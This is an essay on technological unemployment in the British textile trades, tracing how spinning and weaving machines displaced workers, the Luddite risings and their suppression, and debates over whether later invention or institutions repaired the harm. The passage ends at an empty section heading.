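# Technological unemployment and the Luddites: did later inventions or institutions repair the harm to textile workers?

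## How cloth was made, and which machines replaced whom

Technological unemployment is the loss of work caused by a new technique that needs less labour, and it lasts until the people affected find other work. The British textile trades between about 1770 and 1850 are the classic case. Over those decades machines took over spinning, then the finishing of woollen cloth, then weaving, and hundreds of thousands of people lost their work or most of their pay. From 1811 some textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England broke machines in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, and became known as Luddites.

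Britain as a whole later grew far richer than any hand spinner or Luddite could have expected. People still argue about how the harm to textile workers was repaired, and whether the repair reached those who had suffered it. Some credit further invention, which made goods cheaper and opened new trades, while others credit changes in law, bargaining power and poor relief. Judging between these explanations takes some knowledge of how people made cloth by hand, because each machine replaced workers in one job and for a time left those in neighbouring jobs alone.

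### From fibre to cloth

Cotton and wool went through much the same early stages. Workers cleaned the raw fibre and carded it between two boards set with wire teeth until it formed a loose, even mass. A spinner drew out the fibres and twisted them into yarn on a wheel. A weaver then crossed two sets of yarn on a loom. The warp ran the length of the cloth and had to be strong, and a shuttle carried the weft across it from side to side. The historian Edward Baines judged that English cotton machines before 1760 were nearly as simple as India's, apart from a sturdier loom and cards borrowed from the wool trade (*Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning, 1835*).

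Women and children did almost all the spinning, usually at home. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) calls it the largest single manufacturing job in industrialising Britain, and it was also the most scattered. Spinners lived in the cloth districts of East Anglia, the West Country, Yorkshire and Lancashire, and in farming villages where the men did other work. Many stopped spinning at harvest and took it up again in winter. Spinning demanded more skill than its low pay suggests. In Lancashire cotton, one woman carded the fibre and spun it into a thick, loose strand (a roving), and about three others spun her rovings into finished yarn. *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, also by Humphries and Schneider, argues that spinning was hard to combine with minding children, although contemporaries liked to suppose that a mother could do both at once.

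Weaving was mostly men's work, though wives and children helped. The handloom weaver worked a loom in his own cottage with his hands and feet. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimated that a good weaver threw the shuttle about 100 times a minute while the loom was running. He spent roughly a third of his working time setting up and mending broken threads, so he averaged about 65 throws a minute. In a year he could make some 3,060 yards of a standard cotton cloth 28 inches wide.

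Cotton cloth then went for bleaching and often for printing. Woollen cloth needed more finishing. Water-driven hammers, in use since the Middle Ages, fulled it, pounding it into a dense felt. A cropper, or shearman, then brushed up the surface with teasels (prickly plant heads) and cut the raised fibres level with hand shears about four feet long. A slip could spoil a cloth that had taken other people weeks to make. Croppers were skilled men who worked together in the shops of master cloth-dressers, so they could organise more easily than spinners in separate cottages.

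Knitting was a separate trade from weaving. Framework knitters, concentrated in Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire, made stockings and other knitted goods on a hand-operated machine, the stocking frame. Many rented the frame from the hosier who gave them work, and he took the rent out of their pay.

### The putting-out system

Most of these people worked at home for a merchant. Under this putting-out system, the merchant bought the raw material, handed it out, paid workers by the piece for what they brought back, and sold the result. In cotton weaving, contemporaries called this merchant a manufacturer, though he might own no factory. According to Allen, he wound the long warp threads onto a beam ready for the loom and supplied the weaver with the rest of the yarn.

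Piece rates could vary widely. Thomas Griggs, an Essex clothier of the 1740s and 1750s, put the cost of spinning at between 7 pence a pound for the coarsest yarn and 36 pence for the finest. Humphries and Schneider suspect that these figures come from his cost estimates rather than from payments to spinners. Even a reliable rate per pound would not be enough to work out a woman's weekly earnings, because fine yarn took much longer to spin. This is one reason historians still disagree about spinners' pay.

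Under this system, workers controlled their hours but little else. A spinner had work only when a merchant's agent brought fibre, an arrangement that Humphries and Schneider compare to a modern zero-hours contract. Often she could sell her labour to only one yarn merchant. The merchant could check her pace and the quality of her yarn only occasionally, which gave him another reason to be interested in machines.

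The Yorkshire wool trade was organized differently. Many weavers there were small independent producers, and *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history of English industry, describes them keeping one or two jennies at home for their families to work. The jennies let the same family spin more yarn. In the West of England, where capitalist clothiers ran the trade, the same history records that new machines caused conflict between employers and workers. The effect of a machine therefore depended a good deal on who owned it.

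### The machines, in order

Spinning changed first. James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, invented the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s. One person turned a wheel that drove a row of spindles, eight on the early models, while a sliding clamp drew out the cotton as a spinner's fingers had done. The jenny made a soft yarn, good only for weft. It was small and cheap enough for a cottage, but larger versions soon went into workshops, where men often worked them. Use of the jenny in homes declined rapidly from the mid-1780s.

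Richard Arkwright's water frame dates from 1769. Pairs of rollers, each turning faster than the pair before, stretched the cotton, and a rotating arm then twisted the thread and wound it onto a bobbin. Lancashire County Council's *Arkwright Waterframe* describes the first working model as hand-powered. By 1771 Arkwright had a mill in Derbyshire where the River Derwent powered rows of the machines. The prototype spun four threads at once and the 1775 version spun eight, according to the Science Museum Group's *Arkwright's Water Frame, 1775*, and later ones were far larger. The yarn was strong enough to replace the linen thread previously bought for warp.

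Samuel Crompton of Bolton developed the spinning mule between 1772 and 1779, according to the Science Museum Group's *Replica of Crompton's Mule spinning frame*. It combined Arkwright's rollers with Hargreaves's moving carriage. The rollers fed out the cotton, and a carriage of spindles rolled away from them to stretch and twist it, then rolled back to wind it up. The mule could spin very fine yarn, and men usually ran it in the factories.

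All three machines threatened the hand spinners, but the damage came gradually. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, traces it from cotton, the easiest fibre to mechanise, to wool and flax later, and from hand-driven machines to water power and then steam. Most of the new mills were far from the villages that lost the work.

The croppers faced two machines, the gig mill and the shearing frame. In a gig mill, woollen cloth passed over a turning cylinder set with teasels, which raised the surface without hand labour. The idea was old, and Parliament had banned a machine of that name as early as 1551. The shearing frame, which John Harmer of Sheffield patented in 1787, held the cropper's shears in a carriage that moved across the cloth while a crank opened and closed the blades. Together, the two machines left a skilled cropper with very little to do.

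The power loom was the last of the machines to arrive and took the longest to develop. It uses water or steam power to throw the shuttle and press each thread into place, work that weavers had done by hand. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman with little knowledge of machinery, began work on one in 1784 after hearing some Manchester gentlemen discuss spinning over dinner. He spent about £30,000 on the idea but never made it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport succeeded with an 1802 design that used a crank to drive the moving parts.

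By Allen's figures, Horrocks's power loom averaged 35 throws of the shuttle a minute, barely half the speed of a good handloom weaver. It could still compete because a factory ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, its weavers were women on lower pay, and a machine of 1803 that stiffened the warp with flour paste before weaving soon allowed one weaver and an assistant to mind two looms. Richard Roberts's improvements of 1822 raised the average speed to about 76 throws a minute, and by 1842 it had reached 130. The power loom put handloom weavers at risk, but the risk was still small when the Luddites began, since Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813.

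The stocking frame does not belong in this sequence. William Lee invented it in 1589, and it had a hooked needle for every loop, so a knitter could make a whole row at a time. By 1811 it was more than two centuries old, and the framework knitters who smashed frames that year were breaking the tool of their own trade. This is hard to reconcile with accounts of the Luddites as people frightened by a new invention.

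### What counts as technological unemployment

Displacement means that a machine takes over tasks that workers used to do, whether or not anyone ends up without work. A woman who left her spinning wheel one week and started in a mill the next was displaced but not technologically unemployed. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, likewise count a displaced worker as technologically unemployed only if she is not re-employed immediately.

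Economists often use the term "technological unemployment" without defining it. Küsters and Schneider read 133 articles in twelve leading economics journals that used the term, and found that 85 offered no definition. In 95, the writers did not indicate how long such unemployment lasts, and in 67 they did not indicate whether they meant a person, a trade or a whole country. The writers of 97 articles thought it possible, and those of 4 denied it. Küsters and Schneider suspect that some of this agreement is a misunderstanding.

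Suppose fifty spinners all lose their work in 1795. Half find farm work within five years and the rest never earn again, while the number of jobs in Britain rises throughout. An economist who looks at the national unemployment rate will see no technological unemployment, while one who looks at the trade will see a great deal, some of it temporary and some permanent. Küsters and Schneider therefore propose that scholars attach the scale and duration to the term each time, as in "impermanent occupational technological unemployment". The phrase is ugly, but it would prevent some arguments in which scholars mean different things by the same term. They report that Joel Mokyr and his co-authors, in a well-known history of anxiety about technology, doubt that even the temporary kind occurred on a large scale in the Industrial Revolution. Schneider, using parish reports on whether women could find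 employment, concludes that it did, and that it lasted into the 1830s at least. The two sides disagree about the evidence, and also about whose unemployment to look for and at what scale.

The modern international definition of unemployment counts only people who are looking for work, but many former spinners lived with a husband or father and had nowhere to look for it. Humphries and Schneider point out that families absorbed such women, which hid their loss. Britain also kept no national unemployment statistics at the time.

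Many handloom weavers stayed at their looms for less and less money. Allen dates the collapse of their wages to the 1820s and the fall in their numbers to the 1830s and 1840s, so a count of the unemployed would have missed the first decade of harm. Measuring that harm requires the real wage, which is money pay adjusted for the prices of what workers buy. If a weaver's pay falls from 20 shillings a week to 15 while prices also fall by a quarter, his real wage has not changed. If prices stay the same, his real wage has fallen by a quarter, even though he works as much as before.

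### Two kinds of repair

A follow-up invention is a later invention said to undo the harm of an earlier one. The remedy may come in the next stage of production, as when cheap machine-spun yarn raised the demand for handloom weavers, long before the power loom threatened them. It may be a new industry, such as the railways, that employs people with no experience of weaving. Or it may fix a side effect, as a fan does when it draws the dust out of a cotton mill. A woman who lost her spinning work gains nothing from the fan, and a new industry helps her only if it will hire her.

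An institutional remedy is a change in law, bargaining rights, voting rights or public relief. Some remedies prevent or slow harm by restricting or taxing a machine. Schneider found a 1780 booklet that proposed taxing spinning machines because they were replacing workers, which may be the first proposal for an automation tax. Other remedies compensate people for their losses. The main compensation available to textile workers was poor relief, which each parish paid for out of local rates. Economists later suggested other remedies, including the dismissal wage, a charge on firms that replace a worker with a machine, which the American economist Sumner Slichter proposed during the Depression.

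Still other remedies share out the gains. A trade union can do this by agreeing a wage list (a schedule of piece rates) with the employers of a whole town or district, so that no mill can undercut the rest. Voting rights work less directly, by changing who has a say in the other laws.

The two answers are compatible, and Jean-Baptiste Say, an early defender of machinery, held both. A French economist with experience in the cotton industry, he argued in 1803 that building the machines would itself employ people and that cheaper goods would create further demand for labour. He called the hardship in the meantime a passing evil. Küsters and Schneider note that he also expected the government to employ displaced workers on canals, roads and churches while the machines were still spreading.

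## What the Luddites did, what they wanted and how the state answered

Croppers, cotton weavers and framework knitters all asked Parliament for institutional remedies. Most of these requests came before the machine-breaking, and one came during it. Parliament rejected them all and within a few years had also removed most of the old protections the workers were trying to save.

### The laws they asked for

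The woollen workers asked for the least, since they only wanted Parliament to keep existing laws. Besides the old ban on gig mills, a statute of 1555 barred employers from hiring weavers who had not served an apprenticeship. Employers had long ignored these laws. In 1802 opponents of the new finishing machines in Wiltshire tried to have the mills declared a legal nuisance, but the grand jury represented men of property and the attempt failed. Large clothiers lobbied for repeal, and Parliament suspended the woollen statutes in 1803, renewed the suspension each year, and repealed them in 1809. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, calls this a pivotal moment. A society of 3,000 Gloucestershire weavers had instead been campaigning for a wider apprenticeship rule that would also cover the new loom workshops.

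Large numbers of cotton weavers petitioned for a legal minimum wage. In May 1808 the minister George Rose introduced a bill, but he withdrew it when the House of Commons proved hostile. Weavers then held mass meetings in St George's Fields, Manchester, where soldiers shot two of them dead and arrested thirty. A two-week strike across the cotton districts won a 20 per cent rise, but employers cut pay again when trade slackened in late 1810.

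The Statute of Artificers of 1563 required apprenticeships in many trades and let magistrates fix wages every year at Easter. Parliament repealed its wage clauses in 1813 and its apprenticeship clauses in 1814, though *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) dates both repeals to 1814.

The framework knitters had already turned to Parliament in the 1770s, when they formed an association, helped to elect a sympathetic MP for Nottingham and backed a bill to regulate wages and apprentices. When the bill failed, knitters destroyed some 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence against them. They tried Parliament again in the spring of 1812, after a year of frame-breaking. Their leader, Gravener Henson, lobbied at Westminster for a bill against frauds and abuses in the trade, and his committee gathered over 10,000 signatures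 within days. After a parliamentary committee heard the case, MPs removed most of the bill's content and the Lords rejected the rest in July. Lord Sidmouth, by then Home Secretary, said he hoped nobody would bring such a principle before the House again. Henson blamed "Dr Smith's Disciples", the followers of Adam Smith, who held that the state should leave wages and trade alone.

### Nottinghamshire

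A slump set the timing of the risings in all three regions. From 1807 the British government blockaded ports under Napoleon's control. The United States objected and in 1809 closed its own ports to British ships, which cost Lancashire and Yorkshire an important market. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were also poor. *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*, by Navickas, gives the price of wheat in May 1812 as 126 shillings a quarter, twice the average of the 1790s.

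The knitters also had their own grievances. They owed frame rent every week, whether or not the hosier gave them work. People outside the trade had bought frames as an investment and rented them out, which drew in more knitters and pushed pay down. Some hosiers paid in goods instead of money. Knitters also objected to "cut-ups", stockings made from a flat sheet of cloth knitted on a wider frame, which someone else cut into pieces and sewed up the back. A proper stocking came off the frame as a shaped tube. Women and apprentices could make cut-ups after little training. Knitters thought them shoddy, and also illegal, since a charter of Charles II allowed their company to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods.

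The wide frame was an old machine. Knitters had long used it for pantaloons and other articles without complaint, and the *Nottingham Review* wrote in December 1811 that men were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because of the bad work done on them. Other observers disagreed, including the Duke of Newcastle, who told the Home Secretary that manufacturers had a new machine on which women could replace men. The machine was not new, but he had a point that women could replace men on it.

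The protests began in early 1811, when knitters at Arnold, a village outside Nottingham, went into workshops and removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without damaging them. According to Griffin, they left the wires in local churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. On 11 March knitters from the villages gathered in Nottingham to complain about their pay, and that night a crowd at Arnold broke 50 or 60 frames. A fortnight later the hosiers met and recommended a return to the old prices for full-fashioned work, and there was little unrest over the summer as a result.

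Trade worsened in the autumn and more hosiers turned to cut-ups. Threatening letters began to arrive signed "Ned Lud". The name came from a story about a knitter's apprentice who was told to "square his needles", took the order literally and flattened the works with a hammer. On 10 November a crowd attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. The defenders shot one man dead, but the others broke in, smashed every wide frame and left the standard ones untouched. Over the following weeks attacks spread into Derbyshire and Leicestershire, and some Luddites also began to break standard frames if the hosier paid low rates for work on them.

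All this time the knitters were negotiating. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, describes hosiers agreeing to better prices in November, including a rise of sixpence a pair for black silk hose. The knitters printed an address of thanks that listed the firms that had signed, which was an implicit threat to those that had not. But nobody could make the rest of the trade keep to the agreement. Whenever enough hosiers broke it, the attacks resumed, and by the end of January 1812 the *Nottingham Journal* was reporting nearly a hundred frames destroyed in a week.

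Horn estimates that this first Midlands wave destroyed about 1,000 of 25,000 frames in at least 100 separate attacks, causing £6,000 to £10,000 in damage. Smaller waves destroyed a few hundred more frames in the winter of 1812–13, in 1814, and from the summer of 1816 into early 1817. In June 1816 a raiding party wrecked more than fifty lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough, and he moved his business to Devon.

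### Yorkshire

The croppers' quarrel was simpler, since shearing frames did replace them and the laws they had relied on were gone. Some mill owners around Huddersfield had installed the frames by 1809. When the slump came, the small master dressers, who finished cloth by hand, could not match those owners' prices, so they reluctantly began to buy frames too.

On 22 February 1812 about a hundred men with blackened faces broke into a dressing shop at Marsh, near Huddersfield, and smashed its shearing frames, then did the same at Crosland Moor. Afterwards their leader called the roll by number instead of name and marched them away. More raids followed in March. At Honley the Luddites found that James Brook had already taken down his one newly bought frame. They smashed it anyway and left his hand shears alone. By early April most of the small dressers had either lost their frames or dismantled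 them, which left the croppers only the big mills to attack.

On 9 April some 300 men wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury, doing damage estimated at £700. Two nights later a large party attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where he had barricaded the windows with flagstones and kept soldiers inside every night. Under heavy fire, the attackers tried to break down the doors with sledgehammers and then axes. They gave up, leaving behind two men who died of their wounds. Neither man worked in wool. On 28 April gunmen killed William Horsfall, another mill owner with shearing frames, as he rode home from Huddersfield market.

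After that there were fewer attacks on machines and more raids on houses for guns. Farmers grew nervous as well. Navickas found the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, who farmed near Wakefield and owned a threshing machine. Tomlinson wrote that his neighbours were taking theirs down out of fear, although he did not believe any farm labourer in the district was out of work. He kept his own running, and sat up one night beside his stacks with a gun. On 10 May somebody burned a barn containing a threshing machine at Soothill, six miles away.

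### Lancashire and Cheshire

In the cotton districts, the Luddites targeted power looms, which were still rare in 1812. Weavers had asked manufacturers to limit the use of these looms, without success. An informer reported in March that the weavers were "determined to do away with those steam looms".

The attacks there were more mixed than in the other two regions. In Manchester the trouble began on 8 April with a political riot. Tories had called a meeting in honour of the Prince Regent, and a crowd of reformers broke up the Exchange. Food riots spread over the following days. On 14 April a crowd in Stockport broke factory windows around the town and then, more than 3,000 strong, forced its way into a steam-weaving mill at Edgley and destroyed the looms. Two men dressed as women and calling themselves "General Ludd's wives" then led parties round the district, demanding food and money.

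On 20 April a crowd attacked Daniel Burton's power-loom mill at Middleton. The men inside fired back and mortally wounded five. The next day the attackers returned with miners carrying picks and muskets, failed again to take the mill, and burned Burton's house. Troops then clashed with them. Randall's list of the dead includes miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier, but only two cotton workers. On 24 April rioters burned down the mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton, and destroyed some 170 steam looms, equal to about 7 per cent of all the power looms counted in Britain the following year.

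Even crowds this large could be careful about whom they hurt. Thomas Garside, a Stockport manufacturer, received a letter whose writers said they had meant to burn his factory because of the machines in it, but had held back because other small masters rented rooms there. They gave him seven days to remove the machines himself.

### Troops, spies and the gallows

The government treated all of this as close to insurrection. An act of 1788 already allowed judges to transport frame-breakers for up to fourteen years, but nobody had ever used it successfully. On 14 February 1812 the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, introduced a bill to make frame-breaking a capital crime. Horn says Parliament passed it that day, but the Lords did not finish with it until early March. Lord Byron opposed it in his first speech there. Nottingham's town clerk, George Coldham, opposed the Luddites but also had doubts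 about the bill, because his informers had told him they would stop talking if what they said could hang a man.

His warning had substance, since the new law brought few convictions. The judges at the next Nottinghamshire assizes had to use the 1788 act because the offences predated the new one, and they transported five men. Soldiers probably did more to end the attacks. According to Randall, General Maitland had about 7,000 regular troops around Manchester, and there were 4,000 more in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. One estimate that includes local militia puts the whole force at 35,000. Writers on the Luddites often say that this army was larger than the one Wellington took to fight the French in Spain and Portugal. That is true of the force he began with in 1808, which had fewer than 10,000 men.

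Magistrates also used spies, night arrests and very rough questioning, which Randall thinks probably included torture. These methods produced names after months in which people in the disturbed districts had told the authorities nothing. In January 1813 a special commission of judges at York sentenced seventeen men to death, three for Horsfall's murder and the others for the attack on Rawfolds or for raids on houses. All seventeen were hanged within nine days of one another. The Luddites had killed almost nobody apart from Horsfall, but courts across the country hanged more than thirty of them in 1812 and 1813, by Horn's figures.

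### What historians make of them

In 1952 the historian Eric Hobsbawm gave the best-known explanation of machine-breaking, calling it "collective bargaining by riot". He argued that workers who could not strike effectively put pressure on employers by damaging their property, whether or not they objected to the machines themselves. Northumberland miners, for example, smashed pumping engines during a dispute in 1789, although nobody could work a deep pit without them. The description also fits Nottinghamshire well. Knitters there broke the frames of hosiers who underpaid, spared those who agreed to their terms, and were usually willing to stop when the prices paid for their work went up.

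The phrase fits Yorkshire less well. Croppers would not accept the shearing frame at any price, because it left them without a trade. Edward Thompson argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that the risings came as Parliament was dropping its old duty to protect workers and imposing free-market rules against their will, and that by 1812 they were close to revolution. The timing of the repeals supports the first claim. For the second, he could point to secret oaths, drilling and raids for arms, but much of the evidence for a plot came from paid spies, who had reason to find one. Colonel Fletcher's informants told him that 823 weavers had sworn the Luddite oath and that 250 of them had weapons. The croppers' society had also sworn its members to secrecy for years without planning to overthrow anyone. In 1979 the historian John Dinwiddy re-examined the question and found that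 trade disputes and radical politics did become entangled in the north, but he found no sign of this in the Midlands.

The economists Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth (2015) are more doubtful that machines were the cause, and think the role of fear of replacement has been exaggerated, except in Yorkshire. Much of the record supports them, since the stocking frame was not new, power looms were scarce and bread was expensive. Their case is weakest in Lancashire. Weavers there were not yet losing much work to the power loom, but they said plainly that they expected to, and the collapse of their pay in the 1820s proved them right. In Nottinghamshire, the wide frame also let hosiers replace skilled workers with cheaper, less trained ones, which was a kind of displacement even though it required no new invention.

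Randall treats Luddism as a mixture of wage dispute, radical politics and revolutionary talk, in proportions that changed from place to place and month to month. In all three regions, he argues, an older way of settling disputes had stopped working. In the eighteenth century workers rioted, magistrates pressed employers, and the two sides reached some kind of bargain. By 1812 the magistrates in Lancashire were often manufacturers themselves, and the government wanted to crush the rioters. Randall's reading seems the most useful because it explains why similar protests had won concessions a generation before and now led to hangings. It also fits the men's demands, since their letters and petitions mention prices, apprenticeship and the quality of goods at least as often as machines.

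### Did machine-breaking work?

Machine breaking sometimes worked for a while. The Nottingham hosiers raised the piece rates they paid knitters more than once, and some stopped making cut-ups for a time. In Yorkshire the small dressers did not put their shearing frames back up in 1812, and after the attack at Middleton, Burton's firm announced that it would not run its looms again. The large mills had soldiers in them and were not affected.

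The clearest successes came earlier, in places where the trade was spread over many small sites. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept the spinning jenny out of general use there until the late 1780s. An attack in Leicester in 1787 seems to have discouraged employers from using machine-spun worsted for a generation. After the Wiltshire riots of 1802, most West Country clothiers avoided gig mills for several years, and Horn dates the machines' return to after 1815. But the West Country was then losing its trade to Yorkshire, where mills kept adopting the machines. Keeping a machine out of one district did little for its workers if a rival district used it to undersell them.

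The largest attack on power looms came in April 1826, during another slump. Over several days, crowds around Blackburn, Accrington and elsewhere in Lancashire attacked 21 factories and smashed about 1,000 looms worth £30,000, far more industrial machinery than the Lancashire Luddites had destroyed. The attacks made little difference to the spread of the power loom, since Britain had roughly 55,000 by 1829.

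Horn thinks historians have underrated what machine-breaking could achieve because they have looked mainly at England. In France the great outbreak came in 1789, amid the Revolution. On 14 July, as a Paris crowd stormed the Bastille, several hundred woollen workers crossed the Seine into the manufacturing suburbs of Rouen and burned English-style spinning machines. By the autumn rioters around the city had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies. In Troyes a crowd murdered the mayor, Claude Huez, who had been accused on placards of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, even though this put at least 800 people out of work.

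Horn's argument rests mainly on how French manufacturers reacted to machine-breaking. In England, after crowds wrecked his first jennies, James Hargreaves moved to Nottingham, a town already known for frame-breaking, and carried on. Jacques Sauvade, who lost a metalware workshop in Saint-Étienne in September 1789, waited two years for compensation and received 1,500 of the 5,000 livres he had invested. He eventually moved his fork-making to the Vosges, far from the main metalworking region. Textile firms in Troyes dropped their plans to buy Arkwright machines and turned to linen and high-quality handwoven cloth. Horn concludes that English employers could count on state protection that French employers lacked, and that this helps to explain why France was a generation behind by 1815.

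In letters and petitions from Troyes and Normandy, manufacturers did give fear of riots as their reason. It is harder to say how much of the French delay this explains. France also had a revolution, a terror and more than twenty years of war, and Horn himself says that shortages of raw materials, skilled labour and transport helped hold back mechanisation under Napoleon. Earlier historians of French industry, Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel, looked at the same riots and judged that workers' hostility was no serious obstacle.

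### The Swing riots and the threshing machine

Better evidence on machines and unrest comes from farming. Labourers traditionally threshed grain with flails in winter, which could provide up to half of their income for the season. Horse-powered threshing machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. On 24 August 1830, a gang of about two dozen men destroyed a threshing machine in the Elham Valley in Kent. The riots that followed spread over most of southern and eastern England and were named after "Captain Swing", the signature on threatening letters.

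Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used these riots to test whether labour-saving machines cause unrest. They counted the threshing machines recorded in 9,674 parishes, using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 and official surveys of agriculture. They then compared these counts with a list of more than 3,000 riots between 1830 and 1832. Riots occurred in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with at least one. After allowing for population, occupations and distance from the first riot, they found that each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

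A comparison like this could mislead. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, and something else might have produced both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, meaning something that affects riots only through the number of machines in a parish. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soils because heavy clay was hard to work. Between a parish with no heavy soil and one with only heavy soil, the number of recorded machines fell by 0.034 and the number of riots by 0.218. If soil affected riots only through machines, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of one machine, about 6.4 riots.

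That is a very large effect, and it probably overstates the effect of a single machine, because newspapers advertised only a fraction of the machines in use. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If advertisements recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, each advertised machine represents about nine, and the effect of one machine falls to about 0.7 riots, which is still more than twice the parish average.

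The assumption about soil is harder to check. Caprettini and Voth show that parishes with light and heavy soil had similar poor relief, occupations and records of riots before 1830. The last check is weak because it rests on only 679 arson and machine attacks they found in newspapers over some seventy years. Wheat parishes may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Even so, the link between machines and riots appears in both the simple comparison and the soil estimates. It also fits the rioters' actions, since they attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

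The link between the machines and riots was weaker where labourers had other ways to make a living. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by distance from fifteen manufacturing centres, and the link was about a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half. It was also weaker where less of the common land had been enclosed, so that labourers could still keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, because they do not use the soil method, which had too little statistical power in the smaller samples. In a post for LSE they still drew a policy lesson, that governments should consider safety nets and new sources of employment and leave the pace of technology alone. The comparison by distance gives some support to the part about employment, but they did not test safety nets.

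The courts punished the Swing rioters as harshly as they had the Luddites. Griffin records 19 executions, 644 prison sentences and 505 people transported to Van Diemen's Land (now Tasmania). But unlike the Luddites, the labourers got much of what they wanted. In many districts threshing machines did not come back into general use until the 1840s, partly because farmers who repaired theirs risked having their barns burned. *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2017), an earlier version of the soil study, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. This result deserves less weight than the finding that machines caused riots, because the main text of the 2020 article leaves it out, though Griffin and Horn both describe the same delay.

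Threshing machines stood in isolated barns, and their owners had no soldiers to guard them. The machines also saved farmers less than one might expect, because under the poor law the parish had to feed the labourers they put out of work in the winter. Many small farmers joined the protests or quietly encouraged them. The radical journalist William Cobbett changed his mind on this point. In 1816 he told the Luddites in an open letter that the wages a machine saves get spent on wages somewhere else. By 1831 he was asking why a parish should pay iron-founders, machine-makers and horses to do the threshing while its own men did useless work on half a bellyful of food.

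## The case that further invention repairs the harm

Cobbett's first view, that the wages a machine saves are spent on wages elsewhere, was already old when he put it to the Luddites. In 1767 the Scottish economist Sir James Steuart wrote that a machine would normally leave people idle only if it was introduced very suddenly, and that even then the idleness would pass while the gain in output remained. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) make a full modern case for this view in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*.

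Mokyr and colleagues argue that machinery did not impoverish workers in the long run mainly because the early machines could do so little. A spinning mule or a power loom replaced strength and dexterity, but people still had to do all the work that required reading, comparing, calculating or making a quick decision. The mills also needed mechanics to repair the machines, supervisors to oversee the hands, and accountants for firms larger than anyone had managed before. Mokyr and colleagues give most weight to new products, which created whole industries that the economists of the time did not foresee. A handloom weaver's child could go into a cotton mill or train as an engineer or a telegraph operator.

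They accept that the weavers themselves suffered. By their account, factories destroyed the cottage trades quite rapidly after 1815, and most home workers' real incomes fell while factory wages rose. But they call the change "by and large a one-generation affair", relying on John Lyons's 1989 study of weaving families in Lancashire. People could see from the widening gap in pay that the old way of life was ending, and after 1840 more of those who had lost their trade could emigrate to North America.

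They doubt that technological unemployment was widespread partly because working-class leaders complained so much about long hours in the mills. This argument is weak, because mill owners could overwork the women and children they hired while former hand spinners in villages many miles away had no work.

### How a machine can create work

A machine can increase work in its own trade by making the product cheaper. If a yard of cloth takes fewer hours to make, competition between mills brings its price down. People then buy more cloth, and if they buy enough extra, the trade employs more people than before, even though each yard needs less labour. This depends on competition, since a mill owner without rivals can leave the price where it was and keep the saving.

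A machine can also increase work in a neighbouring stage of production. From the 1780s the spinning mills produced so much yarn that, according to Allen, demand for handloom weavers soared and their pay rose. Such work lasts only until someone mechanises the next stage. In Allen's view, the weavers' high pay during the Napoleonic Wars hastened this by giving inventors a reason to develop the power loom.

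In Cobbett's version of the argument, new jobs come from spending on other goods. If a shirt costs a shilling less, the buyer can spend that shilling on something else, and whoever sells it to him may need to hire. The same applies if the mill owner keeps the shilling as profit and spends or invests it. This can create jobs even if nobody wants more cloth. But the jobs may be in another county or require skills that a weaver lacks, and if a foreign customer buys the shirt, the extra shilling may be spent abroad.

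The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks, or with enough hiring in the parts of the economy that work alongside the machines. New tasks are new kinds of work that people do better than machines, such as operating a telegraph. By this argument, cheaper cloth alone would not have been enough to raise wages.

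Acemoglu and Johnson also disagree with Mokyr and colleagues about David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the Luddites' time. Ricardo had thought machinery good for everyone, but in 1821 he argued that it could injure workers, because employers might buy machines with money that would otherwise have paid wages. Mokyr and colleagues note that he thought this a rather special case and expected the demand for labour to recover in the long run. They treat his fears as a brilliant man's mistake and a warning against predicting the end of work. Acemoglu and Johnson think he was probably responding to events in textiles, where cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades.

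In a 2018 model, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explained why new tasks might keep appearing. Firms in the model can pay to invent either machines that take over existing tasks or new tasks that only people can do so far. When firms automate many tasks, they need fewer workers, and wages fall relative to the cost of machines. Replacing a worker then saves less money, so automation becomes less profitable, while inventing new tasks becomes more profitable because labour is cheaper. Inventors therefore turn towards new tasks, and the demand for labour recovers.

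In the model, the correction fails if capital is cheap enough in the long run, because firms then end up automating every task. It also works only through low wages, which are a large part of the harm it is supposed to repair. Allen's history of the power loom fits part of the model, since high wages led to a labour-saving machine. But the correction would have helped the handloom weavers only if their low pay in the 1820s had led inventors to create new work that weavers could do, and soon enough for them to do it.

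### When cheaper cloth means more weavers

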